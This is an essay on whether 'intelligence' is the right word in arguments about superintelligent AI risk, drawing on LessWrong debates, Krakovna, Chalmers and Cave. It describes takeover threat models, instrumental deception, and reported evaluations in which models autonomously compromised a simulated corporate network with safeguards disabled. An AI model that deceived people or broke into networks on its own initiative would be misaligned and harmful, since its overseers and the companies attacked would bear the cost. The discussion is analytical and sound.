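# Whether to say "intelligence" when discussing superintelligent AI, and what to say instead

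## What the word "intelligence" does in arguments about AI risk

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI system that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and writers think such a system could escape human control and do enormous harm, possibly causing human extinction. They have struggled to explain why to people who don't already agree, and some of them blame the vocabulary. "Intelligence" is a loaded term, one whose associations lead listeners to conclusions the speaker hasn't argued for. Some listeners think it implies consciousness, while others think of book learning, a high IQ or a humanlike mind. Some writers suggest using another term, such as "capabilities" or "optimisation process", or describing how the system works without labelling it. Others would rather keep the word and define it.

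In 2012, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute posted *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. He asked readers to help him answer a question that annoyed him, which was whether a machine that clever would work out for itself how to behave well. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes there as cousin_it, replied by describing a conversation he had had several times. His listener says that a smart AI will surely be able to tell right from wrong, since humans can. Slepnev asks the listener to forget the word "intelligence" and picture a machine that looks at every possible action and takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge of the world, the machine might find a way to turn everything into a paperclip factory. It would also resist anyone who tried to stop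 it, because its goal function, the rule by which it scores actions, counts only paperclips.

The listener objects that such a machine "would not be truly intelligent". Slepnev answers that definitions don't matter if somebody can build the machine. The listener then concedes that the machine, though not intelligent, could be very dangerous because it is "super-efficient". Slepnev adds, under his breath, that he means the same thing by "superintelligent".

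He wrote both parts of the dialogue himself, so it is weak evidence of how often people react this way. Still, the listener accepts that a machine could destroy humanity without conceding anything about intelligence, which suggests that the two had never disagreed about intelligence in Slepnev's sense. Another commenter, satt, would have disputed the opening premise on the ground that humans can't tell right from wrong either. Slepnev thought this objection was correct in some sense but useless for explaining why a superintelligence need not share human morals.

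### The definitions and the argument

The idea of such a machine predates the dispute about its name. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good already treated skill and obedience as separate matters, since he wrote that people would need to invent nothing further provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

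In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the definition that most people now use: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both men define superintelligence by how well it performs compared with humans. Neither mentions consciousness, IQ, morals or wants. But "intellectual", "intellect" and "cognitive" are closely related to "intelligence", and a listener who thinks a machine cannot have an intellect will get no further with either definition than Slepnev's listener did.

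The argument that superintelligence is dangerous takes four steps, and the word can enter at each of them.

1. People can build such systems. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, made the case on the podcast Clearer Thinking: the human brain is only so large and runs on 20 watts, while computers are faster, have more memory and run programs that are easy to copy. "Intelligence" here is something that comes in amounts, and the human amount is not the maximum. The step survives without the word, as a claim that programs can come to outdo people at nearly every mental task.

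2. The systems pursue outcomes. Leahy says they will pursue "some goal or another". Neither Good nor Bostrom put goals into the definition, so this step needs support of its own. The word makes the gap easy to miss, because every intelligent creature the listener has ever met wants things. Dmytry, a sceptic in the 2012 thread, pressed exactly here, and called it anthropomorphic to suppose that the machine would care about anything in the real world.

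3. Those outcomes need not be ours. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis: with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" is part of the thesis itself, and this is the step at which Slepnev's listener balked.

4. The systems could prevail over us. Leahy again: humans go to the moon and chimps don't, and humans control the planet because intelligence lets them achieve what they want. In this step the word carries nearly the whole weight. Take it out and somebody has to say what the machine would actually do to win.

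Armstrong supported the third step partly with human cases. His paper *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists highly intelligent scientists who behaved appallingly, among them the physicist Philipp Lenard, a committed Nazi, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. He concludes only that intelligence and ethics seem to vary independently "to some extent", which is about as much as a handful of cases can support, and then asks whether the same would hold for machines. He replaces "ethics" with "final goals" because "ethics" would already suggest something humanlike. A commenter on the 2012 post made the point about ability and goals without using the word "intelligence", by asking how good a chess computer would have to be before it tried to feed the hungry.

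### Three jobs, and three ways to go wrong

People use "intelligence" in several senses and tend to switch between them without saying so. In "artificial intelligence" it names a field. The Open University's introductory course *Machines, minds and computers* says the field aims to build intelligent machines, then warns that nobody can start without a fairly clear idea of what they are trying to build. A spam filter belongs to the field whether or not it is clever. The word names a trait when someone calls a particular person or program intelligent. Leahy, in his remark about the chimps, uses it to explain success, saying that humans came out on top because they had more of it.

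Switching between these uses of "intelligence" causes problems. Because the field is called artificial intelligence, people assume its products have the trait of intelligence, or feel obliged to deny that they do. And because people usually judge the trait by success, the trait then seems to explain the success. None of this requires renaming the field, since the arguments about risk depend on the other two uses of the word.

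Manfred, another commenter in the thread, suggested that the word "may be counterproductive" and that people might go along with the argument unprompted if they heard something plainer. He could be right in at least three ways.

The word "intelligence" can divert a discussion of what a machine might do into an argument about whether it deserves to be called intelligent. This happened to Slepnev, and people still raise the objection he met. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) describes a split among people who think that language models now pass Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Some infer that the models show signs of intelligence. Others say that the models are still not intelligent, and appeal to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols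 he does not understand. This disagreement raises a real question about minds, but it has little bearing on whether a system could take control of a power grid. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, recommends "capabilities" because public discussions of the risk so often get diverted in this way.

The word can also mislead a listener who raises no objection. This listener accepts that the machine is intelligent and expects it to be like the intelligent people they know, with a conscience, or curiosity, or a dislike of pointless projects like making paperclips. This may be the worse of the two failures, since nobody notices it.

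Alternatively, the definition of "intelligence" can assume the conclusion. If the word means the ability to get whatever one is after, then a system with far more of it than humanity would by definition get its way against humanity, and the fourth step needs no further support. But the definition doesn't show that a program that writes excellent software and proves hard theorems has that ability. The definition hides this open question, so a careful listener will feel that something is wrong without being able to say what.

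These problems need different fixes. A one-line definition, or brushing the question aside as Slepnev does, may be enough to keep a discussion from being derailed. A definition probably helps less with false associations, because people go on hearing the ordinary meaning after they have agreed to the special one. Changing the noun doesn't fix a circular argument. If "capability" means the ability to get whatever one is after, the argument is just as circular as before.

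### Doing without the word

Philosophers and forum writers have a general technique for this kind of problem, which is to restate a claim without the disputed word or its synonyms to see what the claim was. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, calls this tabooing a word. He took it from a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or obvious related words. His main example is the old argument over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert is saying that the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry is saying that it causes no auditory experiences, so they don't disagree.

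Tabooing a shared word can also reveal a disagreement that the word had hidden. Yudkowsky's example is "artificial intelligence". He guessed that if a group of futurists were asked whether it would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate each other. If they then had to describe what they expected to see without using that term, "computers" or "think", they might well find that they disagreed.

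Here is the technique at work on one short sentence about AI.

- "A superintelligent AI could take over the world."
- Forbid "intelligent", and "AI" with it, since the I stands for the same word: "A computer system that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks could take over the world." This is only Bostrom's definition pasted in, and "cognitive" is a near-synonym.
- Forbid "cognitive": "A computer system that is better than any human at writing software, doing research, making plans and persuading people could take over the world."
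- Forbid "take over the world": "A computer system that is better than any human at writing software, doing research, making plans and persuading people could gather so much money, equipment and human help that nobody could stop it."
- Say what "it" is doing all this for: "A computer system that is better than any human at those things, and that picks whichever actions it predicts will produce the most of some result, could gather so much money, equipment and human help that nobody could stop it from producing that result."

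The last version is clumsy, but it is much easier to disagree with. One person may doubt that anyone would build a system that pushes so single-mindedly for one result. Another may accept that but doubt that persuasion and good planning are enough to get hold of factories. The first sentence gave neither of them a specific claim to dispute. It also skipped the second step of the risk argument, an omission that becomes clear only in the last version.

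David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (*The Philosophical Review*, 2011) turns much the same idea into a procedure called the method of elimination. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. To test for this, the parties stop using the term and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where the disagreement is about more than words and is part of the original dispute. Roughly, it is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to settle the original question too. The dispute is substantive if there is such a sentence and verbal if there isn't, unless the term was so basic that the remaining vocabulary can't express the disagreement. Chalmers's example of this exception is a language whose only moral term is "good".

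The dispute in Slepnev's conversation is wholly verbal. Without the word "intelligent", the two speakers, as Slepnev describes them, agree on whether someone could build the paperclip machine, whether it could wreck the world, and whether it would have scruples. But Chalmers insists that a dispute is verbal only for particular parties, and the result changes with a different listener. Armstrong had asked his readers to imagine persuading a moral realist, someone who thinks there are objective moral truths. Such a person might hold that any system good enough at finding out truths would find out the moral ones too, and would act on them. That claim can be made without the word "intelligence", and Slepnev would still deny it. Changing the vocabulary won't settle this disagreement, but it does show Slepnev what the disagreement is about.

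Yudkowsky and Chalmers disagree about whether to replace the contested word with new ones. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a substitute. *Taboo Your Words* recommends describing "outward observables and interior mechanisms" instead of relying on any single word. Chalmers accepts new words if each has a stipulated meaning. In what he calls the subscript gambit, the parties replace the contested word with two numbered ones. Intelligence₁ could mean doing well at hard tasks, and intelligence₂ could mean understanding, with a conscience included. Slepnev's listener could then say, without sounding paradoxical, that the paperclip machine has plenty of intelligence₁ and no intelligence₂.

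Most of the proposed replacements for "intelligence" are cheating by Yudkowsky's standard, because "capabilities" and "optimisation process" are also short labels. That standard seems too strict for public argument, where people need a term short enough to repeat. Chalmers himself allows that words matter when they come with fixed associations. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question, but the answer still changes how people feel about the act. The choice of a word for dangerous machines plausibly affects how people feel about them in the same way.

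### Four tests for a replacement

Anyone who proposes a substitute should be able to answer four questions about it. "Super-efficient", which Slepnev's listener came up with on the spot, is a fair test case.

1. Is it true of the systems? Only in one sense. The machine in the story lets nothing get between it and its paperclips. As a computation, though, looking at every possible action in turn is about as inefficient as a method can be.

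2. Does a stranger understand it? Everybody knows the word. Without the paperclip story, however, a stranger would probably think of fuel bills or a well-run office.

3. Does the risk argument still go through? For the listener it did, since he accepted the danger in the same breath. But the story had already supplied a goal and the means to reach it. "Efficient" alone supplies neither, so the second and fourth steps would need arguing from scratch.

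4. Does it bring in new associations of its own? It does. Efficiency is a virtue in most people's mouths, and an efficient machine sounds like one that does a single job and then stops.

The tests conflict with one another. The long rewritten sentence about software, plans and human help does well on the first and third, and a stranger would understand every word, but it is too long for a headline or for repeated use in conversation. A short label fixes that, but it is usually less accurate or brings in new associations.

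## Replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities"

In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, Krakovna proposed that people discussing catastrophic risks from AI talk about "capabilities" or "competence", and say "super-competence" or "superhuman capabilities" instead of "superintelligence". She argued that people like her worry about losing control of systems that can plan far ahead, do scientific research, and manipulate and deceive people, whether or not those systems deserve to be called intelligent.

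### Krakovna's complaints about the word

Her first complaint, which Slepnev's listener illustrates, is that people connect intelligence with being human, conscious or alive, or with having emotions, even though a system could be dangerous without any of these.

She also objects that critics change the standard when an AI system does something impressive, replying that it lacks "true intelligence" or "real understanding". Her example is the "stochastic parrots" argument, which holds roughly that a language model strings words together by their statistics without grasping what they mean. The habit is older than language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) recall in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people regarded mastery of chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, and that the computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly joked that nobody calls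 it AI any more once it works. Critics who talk about capabilities can still move on to the next thing that machines can't do, but they have to name it, so everyone can see later whether a machine has done it.

Other people dismiss the risk because nobody has defined intelligence properly. The investment firm Pebblebed argues on its blog that much of the worry about AI comes from a word with no technical meaning, which can't be used to prove theorems or calculate limits. Saying "capability" instead helps because a speaker can define one capability at a time, by describing a test for it. The new word doesn't answer the complaint by itself, since "capability" has no place in information theory either.

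Krakovna also objects that "intelligence" makes people think of being very good at mathematics before being very good at politics, although political skill is closer to what a system would need to overpower anyone. She adds that the word can suggest a mythical ideal that no actual machine could live up to.

She thinks researchers who want to build systems with real understanding, or to find out whether existing systems have it, should keep talking about intelligence. She would drop the word only in discussions of catastrophic risk. Her evidence for dropping it is her own experience that such discussions have been clearer without it.

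One of Krakovna's own definitions shows that this advice can be hard to follow. To explain what she means by general capabilities, she borrows the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote it as a definition of intelligence. Using "capability" in this sense changes only the label, and the argument stays circular. Her other borrowed definition avoids the problem. It describes AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and one can ask which parts of that work AI already does.

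### The word's history

Krakovna mentions the word's ties to harmful ideologies in a single line. Stephen Cave, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, provides the history behind them in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He argues that people have used the concept to justify ruling over others.

He starts with Plato, who proposed that the ideal state should have a philosopher king. Plato's pupil Aristotle held that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that reason distinguishes the rulers. This ranking put men above women, mental workers above manual workers, and humans above other animals. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power by birth or divine right instead. From the seventeenth century, colonial powers returned to Aristotle's argument for a moral case for conquest. Scientists later tried to quantify the ranking,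 first by measuring skulls, but evidence had discredited that approach by the mid-nineteenth century. Then Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", made the first systematic attempt to measure mental ability directly.

Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find French schoolchildren who needed special teaching. American psychologists active in the eugenics movement adapted it to rank everybody. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to place the "Nordic race group" at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter American immigration laws. "Intelligence" was a marginal word in English until the late nineteenth century and came into wide use as part of the eugenics movement.

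Cave thinks the history may influence how people imagine superintelligence. In a culture that has long treated cleverer people as natural masters, people understandably expect clever machines to enslave them. He adds that affluent white men, whom the scholar Kate Crawford identified as the loudest voices on the subject, have the most to lose if machines have a better claim to intelligence than they do.

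This is a hypothesis about where a fear comes from, and Cave doesn't test whether people who believe in such a hierarchy fear AI more. Even if he is right, people can fear a real danger for a bad reason. Aristotle's claim was about who ought to rule, while the risk argument is about who would win, and a machine could take control without any right to it. A commenter under Krakovna's post similarly distinguished worth from danger, writing that perhaps a poet in Hiroshima in August 1945 had understood the essence of life as nobody else had. The bomb shows that the physicists' kind of intelligence was more dangerous, not that it was superior.

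Cave's account is also awkward support for Krakovna's case, because she thinks the word "intelligence" leads listeners to dismiss the risk, while he thinks it leads some of them to exaggerate it. Both could be right about different listeners. Saying "capabilities" instead doesn't remove the hierarchy, because Krakovna expects more generally capable entities to dominate less capable ones.

Cave gives her better support on a smaller point. In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies with the psychologist Ian Deary's list of things that intelligence tests don't measure, including leadership, charisma and social adroitness. A system trying to recruit human helpers would need these traits, so a listener who takes "superintelligence" to mean a colossal IQ has the wrong idea of such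 a system. Cave takes no position on the science of intelligence testing, and he calls the idea of abandoning the word quixotic.

### A risk claim in capability terms

Consider the claim "A superintelligent AI could break into any company's computers." By December 2026 someone who wanted to make the point in terms of capabilities could say this instead:

With its safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened, simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. No human helped it or defended the network.

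The result comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a practice network for attackers, which AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps to imitate a company doing commercially sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. The models started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research section's chief administrator account.

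AISI gave them only that objective. Unlike in earlier ranges, it had not planted a route for them to find. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, taking a median of 42.6 hours and costing a median of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

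The rewritten claim is better than the original because it doesn't require deciding whether Astra understands anything. The administrator's password hash is equally useful to an attacker either way. The claim also shows progress without calling one model "smarter" than another, because three models faced the same network. And it could have turned out false. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

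It also gives a sceptic something definite to dispute. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network had no security staff watching it, one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off, and the software lacked recent patches. The imaginary company also ran everything on its own premises, which few real companies do. Taking these conditions into account, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. His claim is much weaker than the original sentence, which said "any company's computers", but it is still alarming.

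AISI had worded an earlier result with similar care. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat an easier range in April 2026, AISI described it as "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided that the attacker already had network access. The description includes the action, the target and the condition. "At least" matters too, because a test can show that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools.

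A claim with five such qualifications is more accurate than a slogan, but the qualifications are easy to lose in retelling. Engadget's headline gives the time of the fastest run, which was about a third of the median time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* opens by stressing the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it. It then calls Zero Energy a small, weakly defended network with stronger controls, though AISI used "small, weakly defended" to describe the easier range.

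The rewrite also leaves out most of the risk argument. AISI chose the objective, so the result can't show what a model would pursue if left to itself. Krakovna's own summary of the argument also doesn't explain why AI systems would pursue outcomes that people don't want. It contains only the claims that the world is on track to build generally capable AI and that such AI is likely to outcompete or overpower humans. Replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" doesn't make this omission easier to notice, and may make it harder, since people usually think of a capability as something for its owner to use.

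"Competence" is worse in this respect. A competent plumber fixes the leak and leaves the rest of the house alone, so a "super-competent" AI sounds like one that does what its owner asked, only better. Most people would consider a machine that turned the world into paperclips extremely incompetent.

### The objections under the post

One commenter pointed out that talking about capabilities invites the obvious question of why anyone would build an AI that is highly capable at deception, when leaving that capability out would seem safer. The commenter answered that some methods of creating capabilities are open-ended and may produce deception by accident, because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. Misleading someone who stands in the way is useful for many goals. But the commenter thought this explanation was really about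 intelligence, which brings the speaker back to the word that Krakovna wanted to avoid.

Krakovna conceded that people might well assume that capabilities are independent of one another and that developers can choose which to include, but she thought it fairly easy to explain why developers can't. She argued that a language model that is useful to people and good at modelling the world will be able to deceive them as a side effect, and she pointed to the manipulative behaviour that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already showing. She also doubted that "intelligence" would be any more persuasive, because people who think developers can avoid building deceptive systems, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, tend to reject instrumental convergence as well.

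Another commenter would answer the question more briefly, by saying that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is highly capable at everything. A third suggested using chess as an example, since nobody finds it strange that a program trained only to win might learn to feint.

These replies work, but each adds something the word "capabilities" left out. The chess example adds a goal, and the remark about the companies adds an intention to build something general. Krakovna's reply adds a causal claim, that learning to predict people also makes a system better at misleading them. A speaker who uses her vocabulary should expect to make that claim explicitly and early, because a listener who has just heard a list of separate abilities has no reason to think they are connected.

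Another objection is that "capability" is too broad, since it also covers things that no one in this debate is worried about, such as the strength of a robot arm. The commenter who raised this objection wanted to keep phrases such as "cognitive ability", partly to exclude the robot arm and partly because they make it clearer why the worrying abilities often go together. Krakovna writes that these abilities can exist separately but will probably develop together, since all of them are likely to improve as developers make models larger. So she accepts the connection, but her preferred word doesn't express it.

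The same commenter recommended varying the words. A speaker could switch between "capabilities", "intelligence", "general problem-solving ability" and "planning and inference abilities". If a claim makes sense to listeners in one version but not in another, they notice that they were confused and start thinking about the substance. This resembles tabooing a word, except that the speaker can still use it. It suits a long conversation, where the listener can ask about a confusing phrase. It could backfire in a short article, because a newcomer may reasonably assume that each term refers to something different.

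### Whether the argument needs a single scale

Words like "superintelligence" suggest a single scale, with insects near the bottom, humans higher up and machines rising above them. A list of capabilities does not rank them overall. Whether replacing the scale with a list loses anything depends on how strongly different abilities correlate.

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think intelligence never fit on a single scale. They keep the word "intelligence" and define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system can do well in some of the many possible goals and environments and badly in others. Giving it one overall score requires deciding how much each ability counts, and they argue that any such decision is arbitrary.

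Which of two systems is more capable overall can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 at writing software and 2 at persuasion, while system B scores 5 at both. If the two abilities count equally, A scores higher overall, by 5.5 to 5. If persuasion makes up 70 per cent of the total, A's score drops to 4.1 and B ranks higher, although neither system has changed.

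Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to people. An image classifier may label objects correctly under a huge range of conditions and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. If intelligence were a single scale, that mistake would put the classifier far below any human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistake to being fooled by an optical illusion, which doesn't show that a person lacks general intelligence. They also argue that although language models now score above the human average on IQ tests, this doesn't show that the models can do the other things high-scoring people usually can. By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's success against Zero Energy is no evidence that it could run a company or win an election.

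Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends the ordinary concept of intelligence by comparing it with physical strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and a test of grip. It doesn't require some essence of strength. People use one word for all of these abilities because they nearly always go together. The word is useful even though the question of whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting.

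Alexander argues that mental abilities are correlated about as closely. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that each score perfectly predicted the other. The correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands is 0.76. Squaring 0.72 gives about 0.52, so either SAT score accounts for roughly half the variation in the other, and someone can be a brilliant writer but bad at math.

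He also explains why abilities rise together, which a list of capabilities does not. Brains and artificial neural networks are both general learning systems, and a bigger, better-arranged one with more to learn from improves at many tasks at once. AI researchers spent decades building in expert knowledge of language or vision by hand, but programs that relied on more computing power and data kept doing better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the bitter lesson. If it holds, the same general improvements raise all of these abilities.

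Alexander accepts that some comparisons have no answer, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that IQ tests may track some wider set of abilities in humans. They disagree about how far the correlations extend. The SAT figures come only from humans. Alexander extends the pattern to machines by observing that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the test, but this only compares each model with its predecessors. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have the better case when it comes to comparing humans with language models, because the two differ far more in how they work than successive GPT models do.

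Newer results fit this division. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. A system with one underlying level of skill shouldn't do better on hard problems than on medium ones, unless the difficulty labels, which reflect human expectations, don't fit the machine. Yet the newer model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three of the groups below elite, where Sol had solved only 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Comparing the model with its predecessor is therefore like comparing Tyson with a grandmother, while comparing it with a human expert may be closer to comparing Tyson with Schwarzenegger.

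Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense mostly avoids this difficulty. A system that outperforms humans in virtually every domain ranks above them however the domains are weighted, unless nearly all the weight goes to the few where it doesn't. The ranking is still somewhat arbitrary, because what counts as "virtually every" domain depends on how one divides them up. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main disagreement with Bostrom here is their prediction that machines will remain worse than people at some things for as long as the two are built differently.

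Such a machine could still do great harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. For example, a system could attack power grids without being able to write good poetry. Taking over the world would require a wider range of abilities. In the usual story, one system, or several working together, must be good at software, planning and persuasion. Someone who tells that story in terms of capabilities therefore has to say which abilities the system would need, and why it would have them all at once. Alexander's explanation is a reason to expect many of them to arrive close together, but it doesn't guarantee that they all will. A machine that could write any program but couldn't persuade a stranger to help it might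 be much easier to stop.

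## The charge that "intelligence" explains nothing

Krakovna worried that "intelligence" misleads listeners, whereas Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, thought it conveyed nothing to them. On 15 March 2012 he posted *The Futility of Intelligence*, which attacked remarks he had heard countless times, such as that a general AI "would have a genuine intelligence advantage". He asked what anyone learns from hearing this.

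Much of Kruel's essay is Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence*, now on the site Read the Sequences, with "emergence" changed to "intelligence" nearly throughout. Yudkowsky had objected to people who call intelligence an emergent phenomenon as if that explained it. "Emergent" usually means that a system's large-scale behaviour arises from the interaction of many simpler parts, which is true of everything bigger than a quark. The word fits every outcome, so someone who learns that markets are emergent has no more reason to expect a crash than a boom. Kruel applied the same reasoning to "intelligence", a favourite word of Yudkowsky's own circle.

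The substitution doesn't quite work. To make it fit, Kruel defined AI as the study of systems whose behaviour arises from "thinking" or from the interaction of many low-level elements, and the second half of that definition just describes emergence. Good's and Bostrom's definitions exclude nearly everything. But a weaker version of the complaint still holds, because people can credit intelligence with any success after the fact, whether a machine wins by hacking or by waiting ten years.

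### Deleting the word, or calling it magic

Kruel took two tests from Yudkowsky's essay. One is to delete "intelligence" from a sentence and see whether its meaning changes. The other is to replace the word with "magic" and see whether the sentence becomes any less informative. One of Kruel's examples has an AI "take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" (machinery built on the scale of molecules). Here are both tests applied to that example.

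- Deletion: "The AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology."
- Magic: "The AI will take over the world by using its superhuman magic to invent nanotechnology."

Deleting "intelligence" from this sentence removes very little information. With or without the word, a listener learns what the AI will invent, but not how it will do what human engineers haven't, or how it will get from the invention to the takeover. Replacing the word with "magic" makes the first gap easier to notice, because "magic" appears where a description of the research should be.

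"Magic" isn't a perfect substitute for "intelligence", because a magical AI might conjure the machinery out of the air, while an intelligent one would still need a laboratory, materials and time. People who use the word "intelligence" generally know this, but the sentence doesn't specify how large a laboratory or how much time the AI would need.

Kruel's remedy is to specify the procedure. He accepts saying that a machine is "thinking about" how to sort a list if the speaker adds that it uses quicksort, a standard method that splits the list into smaller and larger items and then does the same to each part. Anyone can then work out what the machine will do.

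The deletion test has critics. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* points out that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" and "consciousness is a phenomenon" are different claims. A commenter under Kruel's essay showed that his result depends on his choice of sentence, because his sentence about nanotechnology already states the AI's method. Suppose the sentence were instead "the AI will use its intelligence to do something no human could foresee." Many actions are unforeseeable, but very few of them end in world domination. The AI would need something to find those few, and the commenter thought it deserved a name.

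That seems right, but the word is only a name. Another commenter compared it to "iron ore" before modern chemistry, when people could describe the rock and how to get iron out of it but couldn't explain why the process worked. They were right that iron ore existed, and Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar reply to people who demand a definition before discussing intelligence. Still, calling a rock iron ore doesn't explain why it yields iron. Kruel could accept all of this, since he was objecting to the use of the word as an explanation.

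### McDermott's warning about names

AI researchers had criticized one another for something similar decades earlier. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics" in his paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, defines these as names for what a programmer would like part of a program to do, rather than what it does. McDermott's example, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that, until proven innocent, such a researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

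McDermott's advice was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. The computer runs the same instructions under either name, so if the program then looks less impressive, the old name had made it look more impressive. Yudkowsky quotes another of McDermott's examples in *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second label is renamed G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which "looks much more dubious". Yudkowsky would rename everything, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell from that that the subject was happiness.

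This test works best on programs that exist, because people can still watch what a program does after it is renamed. GPT-6.2 Astra would still have taken control of AISI's practice network if it were called "G0034". A superintelligence that nobody has built can't be observed under any name, so the investor Keith Adams's complaint that "intelligence" isn't a technical term matters much more for imagined systems than for tested ones.

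### The cheetah and the general

Scott Alexander defended the word in the comments under *The Futility of Intelligence* by comparing intelligence to speed. If someone says that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, listeners learn that it didn't cheat or have a head start, and that its rivals weren't dawdling. Similarly, someone who says that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won his battles because he was intelligent is denying that he won through larger numbers, better weapons or luck.

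The cheetah's muscles and metabolism in turn explain its speed, and something in Lee's brain presumably explains his tactics. Alexander saw no need to include these lower-level causes in every explanation. Nobody explains the First World War by starting with the electrons in the assassin's brain. Alexander argued that an explanation becomes mysterious when it accounts for something by pointing to something else on the same level.

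A commenter replied that luck and skill are hard to tell apart from a distance. A general has a one in sixteen chance of winning four evenly matched battles by luck alone (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Among sixteen equally competent generals, one can therefore be expected to go undefeated, and he will probably have a plausible explanation for his success. Investment companies exploit the same effect when they start many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the rest.

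Alexander answered that if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, four wins make it about 93 per cent likely that the general is skilled. The exact figure is 16/17, or 94 per cent, if a skilled general never loses. But this result depends heavily on the equal starting odds. If only one general in a hundred is that good, then out of 1,600 generals, the 16 geniuses all win four times, and about 99 of the other 1,584 do so by luck. An undefeated general has only a 14 per cent chance of being a genius.

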